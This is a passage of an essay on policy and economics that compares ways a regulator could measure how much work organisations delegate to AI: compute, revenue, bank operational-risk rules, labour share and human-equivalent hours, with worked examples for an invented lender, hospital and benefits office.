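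Some organisations would use more compute for the same work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer. If the hospital always bought the most accurate model for reading scans, and the lender always bought the cheapest model adequate for its work, a cap could soon be too low for the hospital but too high to restrict the lender.

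### The precedent of fishing effort

Many fisheries managers have long used limits of this kind to restrict fishing effort, for instance by setting how many days a boat may spend at sea. Days are easy to check, since an official can see whether a boat is in harbour. But crews buy stronger engines and better sonar and nets, so they catch more fish on each permitted day. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep and often put it at 2% to 4% a year. At 3%, the catch possible in a fixed number of days doubles in about 23 years, whereas the central estimate of the doubling time in AI is seven months.

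Tightening the limit can keep the total down but cause serious problems. As Alaska's halibut fleet grew and improved, managers kept shortening the season, until it lasted only a few days a year by the early 1990s. Crews raced to catch what they could, sometimes in dangerous weather. In 1995 the managers gave boat owners individual shares of a total permitted catch, and the season could last for months again.

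The managers could make that change because they could weigh the catch. Compute corresponds to days at sea and delegation to the catch, but an AI regulator has no way to measure delegation.

### Updating the threshold or adjusting for efficiency

Supporters of compute thresholds know that efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the thresholds as a pragmatic and objective proxy for risk that lets regulators step in early, and proposes letting regulators revise the thresholds quickly. Article 51 already directs the European Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a full new law.

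So far the procedure has not kept the threshold current. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ in September. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

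The delay exists because developers want to know in advance which rules will apply to them. It also does little harm when a threshold only selects models for closer examination, because regulators can still examine a model that the threshold catches unnecessarily. A cap on the amount of delegation would need far more frequent changes, because the work it allowed would grow by 10% a month at the central rate of efficiency gain.

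A formula could make the changes automatically. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as raw operations. It recommends compute mainly as an initial filter for models that need further scrutiny, but a regulator could extend effective compute to inference by multiplying each organisation's operations by an index of how much more efficient AI has become.

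Suppose that in two years the three organisations do the same work with a model of similar size and 1.4 billion tokens. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3.22 a year, the index is 10.4 and the adjusted total is 14.5 billion, close to the original 14 billion. With the low estimate of 1.54, the adjusted total is 3.3 billion, and with the high estimate of 6.75 it is 64 billion. The regulator could not tell whether delegation had fallen by about three-quarters or grown more than fourfold.

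A single index would also be wrong for individual organisations, because efficiency improves much faster for some tasks than for others. The regulator would need one index for reading scans and another for assessing loans, each based on how much compute the task currently takes. But dividing the hospital's compute by the compute per scan gives the number of scans, which the hospital could count directly.

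That calculation would still help catch false reports. If the benefits office reported 100,000 claims and its provider's bills implied enough processing for a million, the regulator would have reason to ask what else the AI was doing.

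## Measuring delegation by revenue

Bank regulators add up mortgages, bonds and credit lines in money, and a regulator of AI might try to do the same by asking how much of each organisation's revenue depends on work that AI does. The lender's loans and the hospital's scans would then both be measured in dollars, and nobody would have to define a decision or count operations.

### The case for money

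Revenue can be added up across organisations, and a dollar is the same unit in a hospital as in a bank. A lender earns the same from a loan whether it logs the application as one decision or three. As with banks' balance sheets, revenue figures already exist, and outside auditors check most of the large ones.

Legislators already use revenue to decide which AI companies to regulate. The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that pass its threshold for training compute and, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a developer cannot escape these duties by splitting itself into smaller companies. From 2027 a state department must review the definitions every year, considering how simple they are to apply and whether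 outsiders can verify them, and revenue meets both criteria well.

The $500 million test measures a company's size, not how much anyone delegates to AI. As *More on SB 53* points out, it counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. An online retailer that trained one very large model could meet the threshold through retail sales alone, while a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would fall below it. This flaw is tolerable for SB 53 because the test is meant to identify "well-resourced" developers. The figure was also partly a political compromise, since legislators raised it from $100 million to address opposition to the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

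A measure of delegation would need the part of revenue that depends on AI, and company accounts have no standard line for that.

### How bank rules treat a risk with no face value

Bank regulators have faced a similar gap with operational risk, which covers human mistakes, failed processes and systems, and outside events such as fraud and floods. A bank that lends 100 can lose 100, but there is no such figure for how much it can lose when a clerk mistypes a payment. Migueis (2018), in *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?*, lists some of the largest cases at US banks, including the Wells Fargo account fraud and multi-billion-dollar settlements over improper mortgage lending before 2008.

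The category of operational loss already covers much of what could go wrong when a bank delegates to AI. The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach* lists model errors, system failures and breaches of customers' privacy among the events that banks must record. If a bank had to compensate people because its AI had misjudged them, the payments would be an operational loss.

With no exposure to measure, the Committee uses income as a stand-in, on the assumption that a bank that does more business has more that can go wrong. The bank first calculates its Business Indicator, which combines its income from interest, services and financial dealing, averaged over three years. It then applies rates that rise in bands, as in an income tax. For a bank with an indicator of €35 billion, the calculation is:

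| Part of the indicator | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First €1 billion | 12% | €0.12 billion |
| Next €29 billion | 15% | €4.35 billion |
| Last €5 billion | 18% | €0.90 billion |
| Total: €35 billion | | €5.37 billion |

The €5.37 billion, which the Committee gives as its own worked example, is the Business Indicator Component. The standard then adjusts it for the bank's record of losses. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years, and the adjustment is:

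multiplier = ln(*e* − 1 + (loss component / Business Indicator Component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *e* is about 2.718. If this bank has lost an average of €358 million a year, its loss component is also €5.37 billion, so the multiplier is 1 and the required capital stays at €5.37 billion. If it has lost twice as much, the multiplier is 1.24 and the requirement is €6.7 billion. With no losses, it would still need €2.9 billion, so the requirement depends more on the bank's income than on its loss history.

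Supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which leaves income as the only input. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Australia ignores past losses, while Canada counts them. In March 2026, the United States proposed leaving out the multiplier, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December.

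In the last step, the bank multiplies the requirement by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum for total capital. The €5.37 billion becomes €67 billion of risk-weighted assets, which the bank adds to those for its loans. A common unit for delegation would have to combine loans, scans and claims in the same way.

### Why the older rule could move the wrong way

Until the end of 2022, the Basel Committee's simplest method for operational risk required a bank to hold capital equal to 15% of its average gross income over the previous three years. *OPE20 Basic indicator approach* defines gross income as net interest income plus net income from other sources. A bank with gross income of €10 billion in each of the three years needed €1.5 billion of this capital.

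If a crisis cut the last year's figure to €1 billion, the average would drop to €7 billion and the requirement to €1.05 billion, a 30% reduction just as the bank got into trouble. The rule also left out any year in which gross income was zero or negative, so if the bank had instead recorded minus €1 billion, only the other two years would have counted and the requirement would have stayed at €1.5 billion.

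Something like this happened after 2008. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, quote the Committee's admission that operational failures had become more frequent and more severe while capital requirements under the simpler methods had stayed stable or fallen. Gulija explains that losses on interest or fees reduced gross income, which lowered the required capital. In its guidance to supervisors, reproduced in Better Regulation's *SRP34 Operational risk* (2020), the Committee also warned that gross income was only a proxy and could understate the risk at banks with low margins.

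The Business Indicator partly fixes this. It takes the absolute value of certain net items, so a trading loss of €2 billion adds as much to the indicator as a gain of €2 billion. But regulators still have to decide what counts as income. If a bank receives €10 in fees and passes €7 to partners, its fee income is €10 gross and €3 net. Debevoise reports that the US agencies switched from gross to net figures for such income in 2026 because gross figures were a main reason their 2023 proposal would have required too much capital. In March 2026, the Basel Committee was still clarifying how to treat rent from investment properties, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026).

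### How well income predicts operational losses

Income does carry information about operational losses. In *Operational risk* (2014), the Basel Committee called its proposed new indicator "statistically superior" to gross income. It also found that a bank's size was a significant driver of risk, but its mix of business lines was not. Peters and colleagues objected that the single formula treats every bank's losses as following one pattern, whatever the bank's business, size or country.

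Migueis cites earlier work showing that income and past losses both help predict later losses. But by 2018 the Committee had published no evidence that its particular formula predicted them.

Later research suggests that income misses some differences in risk between banks. In *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, Curti and Migueis (2023) controlled for a wide range of financial characteristics and found that US banks' past losses still helped to predict future ones. The journal version reports that this held for every type of loss event. Curti and Migueis suggest that past losses reflect things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. Two hospitals with equal revenue could differ in the same way if the radiologists at one examined the AI's work and those at the other approved it unread.

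Banks' trade groups have compared the charge with actual losses. The Bank Policy Institute's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a letter arguing for lower requirements, put operational losses from events in 2008, the worst year on record, at 15.5% of revenue at eight large US banks. The proposed rule alone would require capital equal to 15.9% of revenue. The letter acknowledges that the 2008 figure assigns to one year legal costs that banks recognised over many years. Even so, an income-based charge appears to be a sensible size for the group, though this doesn't show that it fits each bank.

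The choice of method also has a large effect on measured risk. Debevoise reproduces the agencies' estimate that the largest US banking groups would have $927 billion of risk-weighted assets for operational risk under the new formula, compared with $1,745 billion under their own models. Measured risk would drop by 47% without any change in what the banks do.

Bank regulators can at least check these numbers against decades of recorded operational losses, which an AI regulator would lack.

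### The three organisations measured by revenue

Suppose the lender has revenue of $200 million a year and the hospital $500 million. The benefits office is a public body that charges no fees, so it earns no revenue.

A strict rule would count revenue only where AI runs a process without review. Multiplying each organisation's revenue by the share of decisions that AI makes alone gives a simple estimate of this. A loose rule would count all revenue from any process that uses AI.

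| Organisation | Revenue | AI runs the process | AI touches the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | $200 million | $180 million | $200 million |
| Hospital | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Benefits office | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All three | $700 million | $280 million | $700 million |

Total exposure is 40% of revenue under the strict rule, where the lender has the largest exposure, and 100% under the loose rule, where the hospital does. Auditors could confirm every revenue figure and still be unable to tell which total is right.

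The benefits office has zero exposure under both rules, even though its AI decides 50,000 claims a year on its own and a wrongful refusal could leave a family without money for food. This is an extreme case of the problem the Committee warned about with low-margin banks. Courts, police forces and tax offices would also have little or no exposure, though their delegation matters most to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

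Even the lender's $180 million is doubtful, because it assumes every decision brings in the same amount. If clerks review the largest loans and those loans earn $100 million, AI's part is only the remaining $100 million. Refused applicants bring in nothing, so the measure gives no weight to wrongful refusals. A fault that made the AI turn away thousands of good borrowers would reduce the lender's revenue, so its measured exposure would fall while the harm grew. A bank's required capital could fall in the same way under the old gross income rule.

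### Dividing revenue between AI and people

A better attribution rule would not solve the problem, because AI and people earn the revenue jointly. Suppose the lender would earn $90 million with only its AI, $40 million with only its loan staff, and $200 million with both. Losing the AI would cost it $160 million, and losing the staff would cost it $110 million. If the regulator credited each with the corresponding loss, the credits would total $270 million, more than the $200 million the lender earns.

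The Shapley value, from game theory, divides revenue among inputs so that the shares always add up to the total. Each input's share is the revenue it adds when the inputs are introduced one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The AI adds $90 million if it comes first and $160 million if it comes second, so its share is $125 million. The staff get the remaining $75 million.

That answer depends on what the regulator lists as an input. The lender also needs money to lend, and without it would earn nothing. With that money as a third input, there are six possible orders in which to add the inputs. The AI adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before the money, $90 million in one of the others, and $160 million in the other two. Its average is $410 million divided by six, or about $68 million. Listing the money as a separate input has cut the credit for AI by nearly half, even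 though the business is the same.

The calculation also depends on what the lender would earn without its AI or without its staff, and nobody observes either amount. A lender that dismissed most of its loan officers years ago could only guess at its earnings without AI.

### Falling prices and work that nobody sells

Revenue can shrink while delegation stays the same. If all lenders adopt AI and competition forces them to pass the savings on to borrowers, the invented lender's revenue might fall from $200 million to $150 million on the same million applications. The part attributed to AI would fall from $180 million to $135 million, although AI would still make 900,000 of the decisions alone.

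A regulator could avoid attribution by counting what organisations pay for AI, which is on their invoices. But at an invented price of $2 per million tokens, the 14 billion tokens that the three organisations use would cost only $28,000 a year, one ten-thousandth of the $280 million in the table. If the price fell at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured, spending could also drop to a few thousand dollars within a year with no change in the work.

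Ordinary inflation is a much smaller problem. It slowly erodes any fixed dollar limit, but regulators know how to correct for it. According to Debevoise, the US bank proposal would adjust nine dollar thresholds for consumer prices every two years. No comparable official index exists for the price of a unit of AI work.

Some delegated work never leads to a sale. The hospital might train its own model to plan nurses' shifts, or the lender might let an AI agent maintain its software. An organisation that runs its own model doesn't pay a provider for it either. A failure could still close a ward or stop every loan.

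### Exaggerated claims about AI

Companies that want to attract investors have a reason to overstate how much AI does. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, a firm that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the Commission found that the vast majority of orders had needed human intervention. A regulator who relied on Presto's account would have credited AI with work that people were doing.

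A limit on delegation would give companies the opposite incentive, to tell the regulator that AI only assists. Comparing what a company tells its investors with what it tells its regulator might expose some false reports. It would not resolve the hospital's case, because the hospital could truthfully tell donors that AI supports $500 million of care and tell the regulator that AI runs $100 million of it.

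### AI in the national accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), has a separate category for AI within computer software. The United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed the standard in March 2025, and countries are expected to adopt it around the end of the decade. National accounts might seem to offer an alternative to company reports, and a source for the figure Kulveit and colleagues want on AI's share of national output.

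The new category will record investment in AI systems, not the work they do. If the lender builds a model for its own use, statisticians will generally value it at what it cost to build. If the hospital pays a provider for each scan, the payment is a running cost for the hospital and output for the provider. The accounts don't show how many loans or scans people have handed over to AI in either case.

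The accounts do give the benefits office a value above zero, because statisticians value free public services at what they cost to provide, mainly wages and supplies. Suppose the office costs $30 million a year to run and AI alone decides half of its claims. The measure would then count $15 million as delegated. If AI's share of claims rose to 80% and the office cut its costs to $12 million by dismissing staff, the measure would fall by more than a third, to $9.6 million, even though delegation had risen by more than half. To avoid this kind of distortion, some statistical offices track the growth of public services by counting the services delivered, which for the benefits office would mean going back to counting claims.

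### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, mostly as wages. If AI takes over that work, income should move from employees to the owners of AI systems and data centres. A regulator could watch for this shift without deciding which revenue AI had earned. The measure is also directly relevant to the dependence on human work that is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

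Many other things change labour's share. It can fall because a few dominant firms raise their prices or because companies move factories abroad, and it often rises in a recession, when profits drop faster than wages. The published figure also depends on how statisticians classify income. A shopkeeper's earnings, for example, are partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall in the published US figure to how statisticians estimated this split.

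How statisticians treat software may matter even more. Suppose a company pays its suppliers, including 10 for software, and has 100 of income left, of which 60 goes on wages. If statisticians reclassify the software as an investment, they no longer subtract the 10, so measured income rises to 110 and labour's share falls from 60% to 54.5%, although nobody's pay has changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that counting software, research and similar products as investment explained the whole long-run decline in labour's share in the US. More spending on AI systems, if recorded in the same way, could lower labour's share further even where AI replaced no one.

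Cheap AI could have the opposite effect and make a large transfer of work look small. Suppose an economy has two sectors that each earn 50 and pay 60% of their income in wages, so labour's share is 60%. AI takes over all the work in the first sector, and competition drives its prices down until it earns only 5. Customers save 45 and spend it in the second sector, which now earns 95 and pays 57 in wages. Labour's share has fallen by only three percentage points, to 57%, even though AI now does all the work that half the economy used to do.

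## Measuring delegation by the human working time it replaces

Wages are a poor guide to how much work AI has taken over, but a regulator could try to measure the work itself. Human-equivalent hours are the time people would have needed for the work that AI now does:

human-equivalent hours = number of tasks × human time per task

Human working time applies to more sectors than decisions, tokens or revenue, because people can do, or once did, most of the work that organisations now give to AI. For example, a person might need 10 minutes for a loan application, 30 minutes for a scan and an hour for a benefit claim.

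| Organisation | Human time per decision | Hours for decisions AI makes alone | Hours for all decisions | AI's share of hours | AI's share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10 minutes | 150,000 | 166,667 | 90% | 90% |
| Hospital | 30 minutes | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Benefits office | 60 minutes | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| All three | | 220,000 | 366,667 | 60% | 76.2% |

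The 220,000 hours are roughly the work of 130 full-time employees. The combined share is lower than the share of decisions because the lender's decisions are quick, making up 77% of the decisions but only 45% of the time. The benefits office, which had no exposure when measured by revenue, accounts for 23% of the delegated hours.

The table assumes that the cases AI handles would take people as long as the cases people review. If the lender's software sends its clerks the most complicated applications, and each of those takes 40 minutes, AI's share of the lender's hours falls from 90% to 69%, while its share of decisions stays at 90%.

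### Splitting, padding and clicking

Hours are harder to distort than a count of decisions. If the lender logs each application as three decisions that take 2, 5 and 3 minutes, the total is still 10 minutes. The total also stays the same if an agent takes 40 steps per application, or if the lender switches to a model that uses a tenth of the tokens. Logging 600,000 small human choices cut the lender's automated share of decisions from 90% to 56.25%. At five seconds each, those choices would add only 833 hours, and the automated share of hours would be 89.6%.

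A regulator could also subtract the time that people still spend on each case. If clerks spent ten seconds clicking "approve" on each of the lender's 900,000 automated decisions, its delegated hours would fall by less than 2%, to 147,500. In a count of decisions, the same clicks reduced the lender's automated share to zero.

Subtracting human time also counts partial delegation. If a radiologist needs 30 minutes to read a scan unaided but only 10 to review an AI's reading, the hospital's 160,000 reviewed scans save about 53,000 hours, and its total rises from 20,000 hours to 73,000. But some of that saving may have nothing to do with delegation. A radiologist who uses AI to measure a tumour in seconds may still make every judgement about it, and faster software for opening images would also save time.

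### Scoring the work of a whole economy

Nobody can time every task in an economy, so researchers who study AI and employment start from a standard list of tasks. Most use O\*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation as a set of tasks. They rate how far AI can do each task, weight the tasks within each occupation, and weight the occupations by how many people work in them.

Suppose a loan officer has three tasks: assessing applications (weighted 60%), meeting customers (25%) and chasing late payments (15%). If AI could take over assessing applications and chasing late payments, the occupation would score 75%. If a country had one million loan officers and three million builders, and the builders' work scored 5%, the national figure would be (1 × 75% + 3 × 5%) / 4, or 22.5%.

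The rating decides what such an index measures. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, rated what AI agents could take over. Their Agent Delegability Index covers 18,796 O\*NET tasks and 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers. They gave each task one of four levels:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| No meaningful role | An agent cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task. |
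| Augmentation | A person does the task with AI's help at each step. |
| Partial delegation | An agent can do substantial parts alone, but a person must do an essential step or check the work. |
| Full delegation | A person only assigns the task and accepts the result. |

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task against the publicly available agents of October 2026, which have no robot bodies. The models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and the researchers used the lower rating for those.

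They concluded that 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable and that 2.5% is fully delegable. The at least partly delegable share is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people do farming, crafts and other physical work. Managers had the largest such share, at 81.8%, but very little of their work was fully delegable. Clerical work had the largest fully delegable share.

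The 35.2% measures "task time" only loosely. Each task's weight is its importance multiplied by its frequency, both from surveys of US workers. A one-minute task therefore weighs as much as a one-day task if workers consider them equally important and do them equally often. A task also counts in full even if an agent could do only half of it. When the researchers instead used the models' estimates of how much of each task's working time an agent could take over, the world figure was 29.5%. This is closer to a measure of hours, but it still weights tasks by importance and frequency.

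The result also depends heavily on which AI does the rating and what instructions it gets. Sonnet alone gives 35.3% and Haiku alone 51.4%. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under neutral instructions, and 56.8% under a standard prompt that described it as a coding agent. People who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers found 45.7% at least partly delegable, compared with 36.7% for the two models' combined rating. This suggests that the 35.2% is low, although the group was not fully independent because one of the paper's two authors led it.

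Before collecting the ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño predicted that their index would correlate with older measures of exposure to AI at between 0.40 and 0.80. They wrote that a higher figure would mean it added little to those measures. Their index correlated at 0.93 with a 2024 index that measures exposure by whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. They accept that their ranking of occupations is not new, but argue that their index is valuable because it separates partial from full delegation and records what prevents full delegation, such as a legal requirement for a person to sign. The index correlated less strongly, at 0.69, with observed use of Claude by occupation.

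The index measures what people could delegate, so it would stay the same if the invented lender switched off its AI. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call it an upper bound on delegation, but actual delegation may exceed it, because an organisation can hand over work that AI does badly. If the benefits office let an agent decide cases that no agent can judge properly, its exposure would be severe, but the index would count those tasks as work for people.

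A score from one country may also be wrong in another. A filing task that is easy to automate in an office with digital records may be impossible to automate in one that keeps everything on paper. The Agent Delegability Index gives a task the same rating everywhere, so its results differ between countries only because their mixes of jobs differ. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate nearly the same list of tasks separately for 124 countries, asking whether automation of any kind, including robots, was economically feasible there. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings changed from exposed under US conditions to unexposed under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

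### Measuring delegation from published instructions

Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring actual delegation with an index built from about 888,000 instruction files for AI agents. A language model converts the description in each file, and each O\*NET task, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more similar a file's list is to a task's, the more closely the agent's job matches the task. A task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance.

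Among 748 occupations, computer programmers scored highest on this Agentic Adoption Index, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041. Management analysts and technical writers also scored near the top, and roofers near the bottom. Scores rose with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the best-paid professionals are unable to write down their work as instructions or prefer not to.

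The scores can rank occupations, but each score is an average over every file in the collection, so the programmers' score of 0.191 does not mean that they have delegated 19% of their work. If people published a million new files about gardening, the programmers' score would probably fall even if programmers delegated as much as before. Multiplying the scores by working hours would therefore not produce a number of delegated hours.

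The files come from GitHub, so they overrepresent technically skilled people who adopt AI early and like to publish what they build. The invented benefits office could automate all its claims without publishing any instructions. Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in about 53,000 instructions from a separate marketplace, which suggests that the results do not depend on one website, although people who share agent instructions on a marketplace are also unusual.

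The index correlates at 0.56 with a measure of what AI could learn to do, but at only 0.26 with observed use of Claude. Lee and colleagues suggest that because writing instructions takes effort, people do it only when the technology works reliably. Part of the pattern could also come from the method, since descriptions of office tasks may resemble agent instructions more than descriptions of roofing do, regardless of what people have delegated.

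### What usage records add

AI companies can directly observe how people use their models. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and measures observed exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. In the version that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, scores ranged from 0 to 0.75. The median occupation scored 0, compared with 0.52 on a measure of what language models and related software could speed up.

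For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 of their answers to their usage. Respondents reported that AI could do a larger share of their tasks entirely on its own than Anthropic had observed in their occupations, but a smaller share than theoretical estimates suggest. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, so these answers are a poor guide to the workforce as a whole.

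The June edition also shows that the same output can involve very different amounts of delegation. When people wrote a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat and office products, the median conversation had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. If a person would need three hours to write the post unaided, both cases would count as three human-equivalent hours unless the regulator subtracted the time the user spent on the 13 rounds.

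Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task and contributes little else. In a 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic classified 77% of businesses' use through its programming interface as automated, compared with about half of use on its chat site. In February 2026, Anthropic found that collaborative rather than automated use had increased slightly on both the interface and the chat site.

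One of the index's measures is very close to human-equivalent hours. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January edition, Anthropic now estimates how long a person without AI would have needed to do the work in a conversation. Anthropic's sample covered about two million conversations and records of business use. Adding up such estimates for all its traffic would give the human-equivalent hours of work done through one provider.

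The total would need heavy correction before a regulator could use it. Claude itself supplies the time estimates. In the June data, around 35% of chat and office conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends were personal, so the total would include uses such as recipes and fan fiction. It would also mix tasks people handed over with tasks they only wanted advice on.

Machine hours are easier to record, but they don't measure the human working time replaced. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the agents working interactively with the company's employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. An hour of work by an agent three times as fast as a person replaces three human hours, but an hour spent on a draft that the employee throws away may replace none.

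Staffing records would not reveal the replaced hours either, because an organisation may delegate thousands of hours of work to AI and keep the same staff, who then do other things. Anthropic researchers interviewed people at 58 businesses for *Working with AI* (2026) and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring.

### Timing people on the same tasks

A regulator could get defensible human times by having people do the work under test conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done this for software tasks. It hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents and finds each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

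In METR's original model, an agent's probability of success *p* depends on the human time *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *a* reflects the agent's ability and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate declines as tasks get longer. When the probability of success is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of *a*/*b*. If *a* is 6, *b* is 1 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The agent would succeed on 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

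METR researchers updated these measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The newly added tasks are far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the times these new tasks would take a person are estimates.

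A time horizon describes how hard a task an agent can manage, not how much work it has taken over. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but they add up to a thousand human-equivalent hours. If loans resemble METR's tasks, the lender's AI needs a horizon of only about ten minutes to take over half of a year's loan decisions, even though those decisions add up to tens of thousands of hours.

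The time a task takes people is also an inconsistent measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If the same were true of loans and scans, the hospital's 30-minute readings would be about as hard for AI as the lender's 10-minute applications. A regulator could still add up the hours, but could not use them to predict where AI would make more mistakes.

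METR's experience also shows how uncertain human times are, even when researchers time professionals doing the task. Typically about four people attempted each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The people METR tests are new to the task, much like freelancers or recent hires, so they probably take longer than experienced staff.

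*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the lender's 10 minutes would put its delegated hours anywhere from 65,000 to 345,000, and the combined share for the three organisations between 50% and 71%. The estimated doubling times of the horizons changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. Similarly, if a regulator kept the human time per task fixed, an error in it would distort an organisation's total but not the total's percentage growth.

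Outside software, the regulator would have to start almost from nothing. It could choose a few hundred loan applications, scans and claims, time experienced staff as they assess them without AI, and publish the average times for all organisations to use. Setting the times centrally would matter because an organisation that supplied its own could halve its measured exposure by reporting 5 minutes instead of 10.

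### What an hour leaves out

Unlike revenue, the human working hours that AI replaces can be compared across public bodies and companies. They are also directly relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' concern that institutions will stop needing people, because they include all the work that people used to do, even where cheap AI has barely changed labour's share of income.

But an hour of trivial work counts the same as an hour of grave work. Like a count of decisions, total hours would not change if an AI switched from reading wrist X-rays to reading equally quick cancer scans. Some of the most serious decisions are quick. A judge may decide in ten minutes whether to keep someone in jail before trial, and that would count the same as a routine loan application that takes ten minutes. Experts also often need less time than beginners for the same decision, so if the regulator used experts' times,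 the work that depended most on expertise could count for little.

Another problem is work that no person would have done. Suppose the lender has AI examine 100 million account transactions a year for signs that borrowers are in trouble. At a minute each, people would need 1.7 million hours, more than seven times the delegated hours of all three organisations combined. No lender would have hired a thousand people to do this. Counting the work at its full human time would make it most of the total, but counting it as zero would leave out a system that could wrongly freeze thousands of customers' accounts. Such work is likely to grow, because AI can cheaply check, monitor and rewrite things that no one would have paid a person to work on.

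Human times also become outdated as people stop doing the work. Ten years after the lender automated its loans, few of its staff might remember how to assess one unaided. A new timing exercise could then change the lender's total even if AI was still making the same 900,000 decisions. If staff took 15 minutes per loan instead of 10, the total would rise from 150,000 hours to 225,000. If the regulator let them use modern software and they took 2 minutes, it would fall to 30,000.

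The regulator could avoid this by fixing the times in a base year. Engineers did something similar with horsepower, which James Watt used in the eighteenth century to tell customers how many horses a steam engine could replace. The unit outlasted the working horse because Watt defined it physically, as the power needed to lift 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, so anyone could test a new engine against it. An hour of loan assessment has no physical definition. A base-year figure would work as long as the lender assessed similar loans in a similar way, but the regulator could not extend it to new tasks that people had never learned to do.

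## Measuring who can still decide, and how fast people could take over

Decisions, tokens and human-equivalent hours all grow with the amount of work that AI does, but that amount may not show how much control people keep. The lender could delegate a million routine loan decisions while its managers keep every important choice, or it could lose control of the whole business by delegating one choice a year, its lending policy. A regulator could instead ask who can still settle a decision and how long people would need to take the work back.

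### Decisive coalitions

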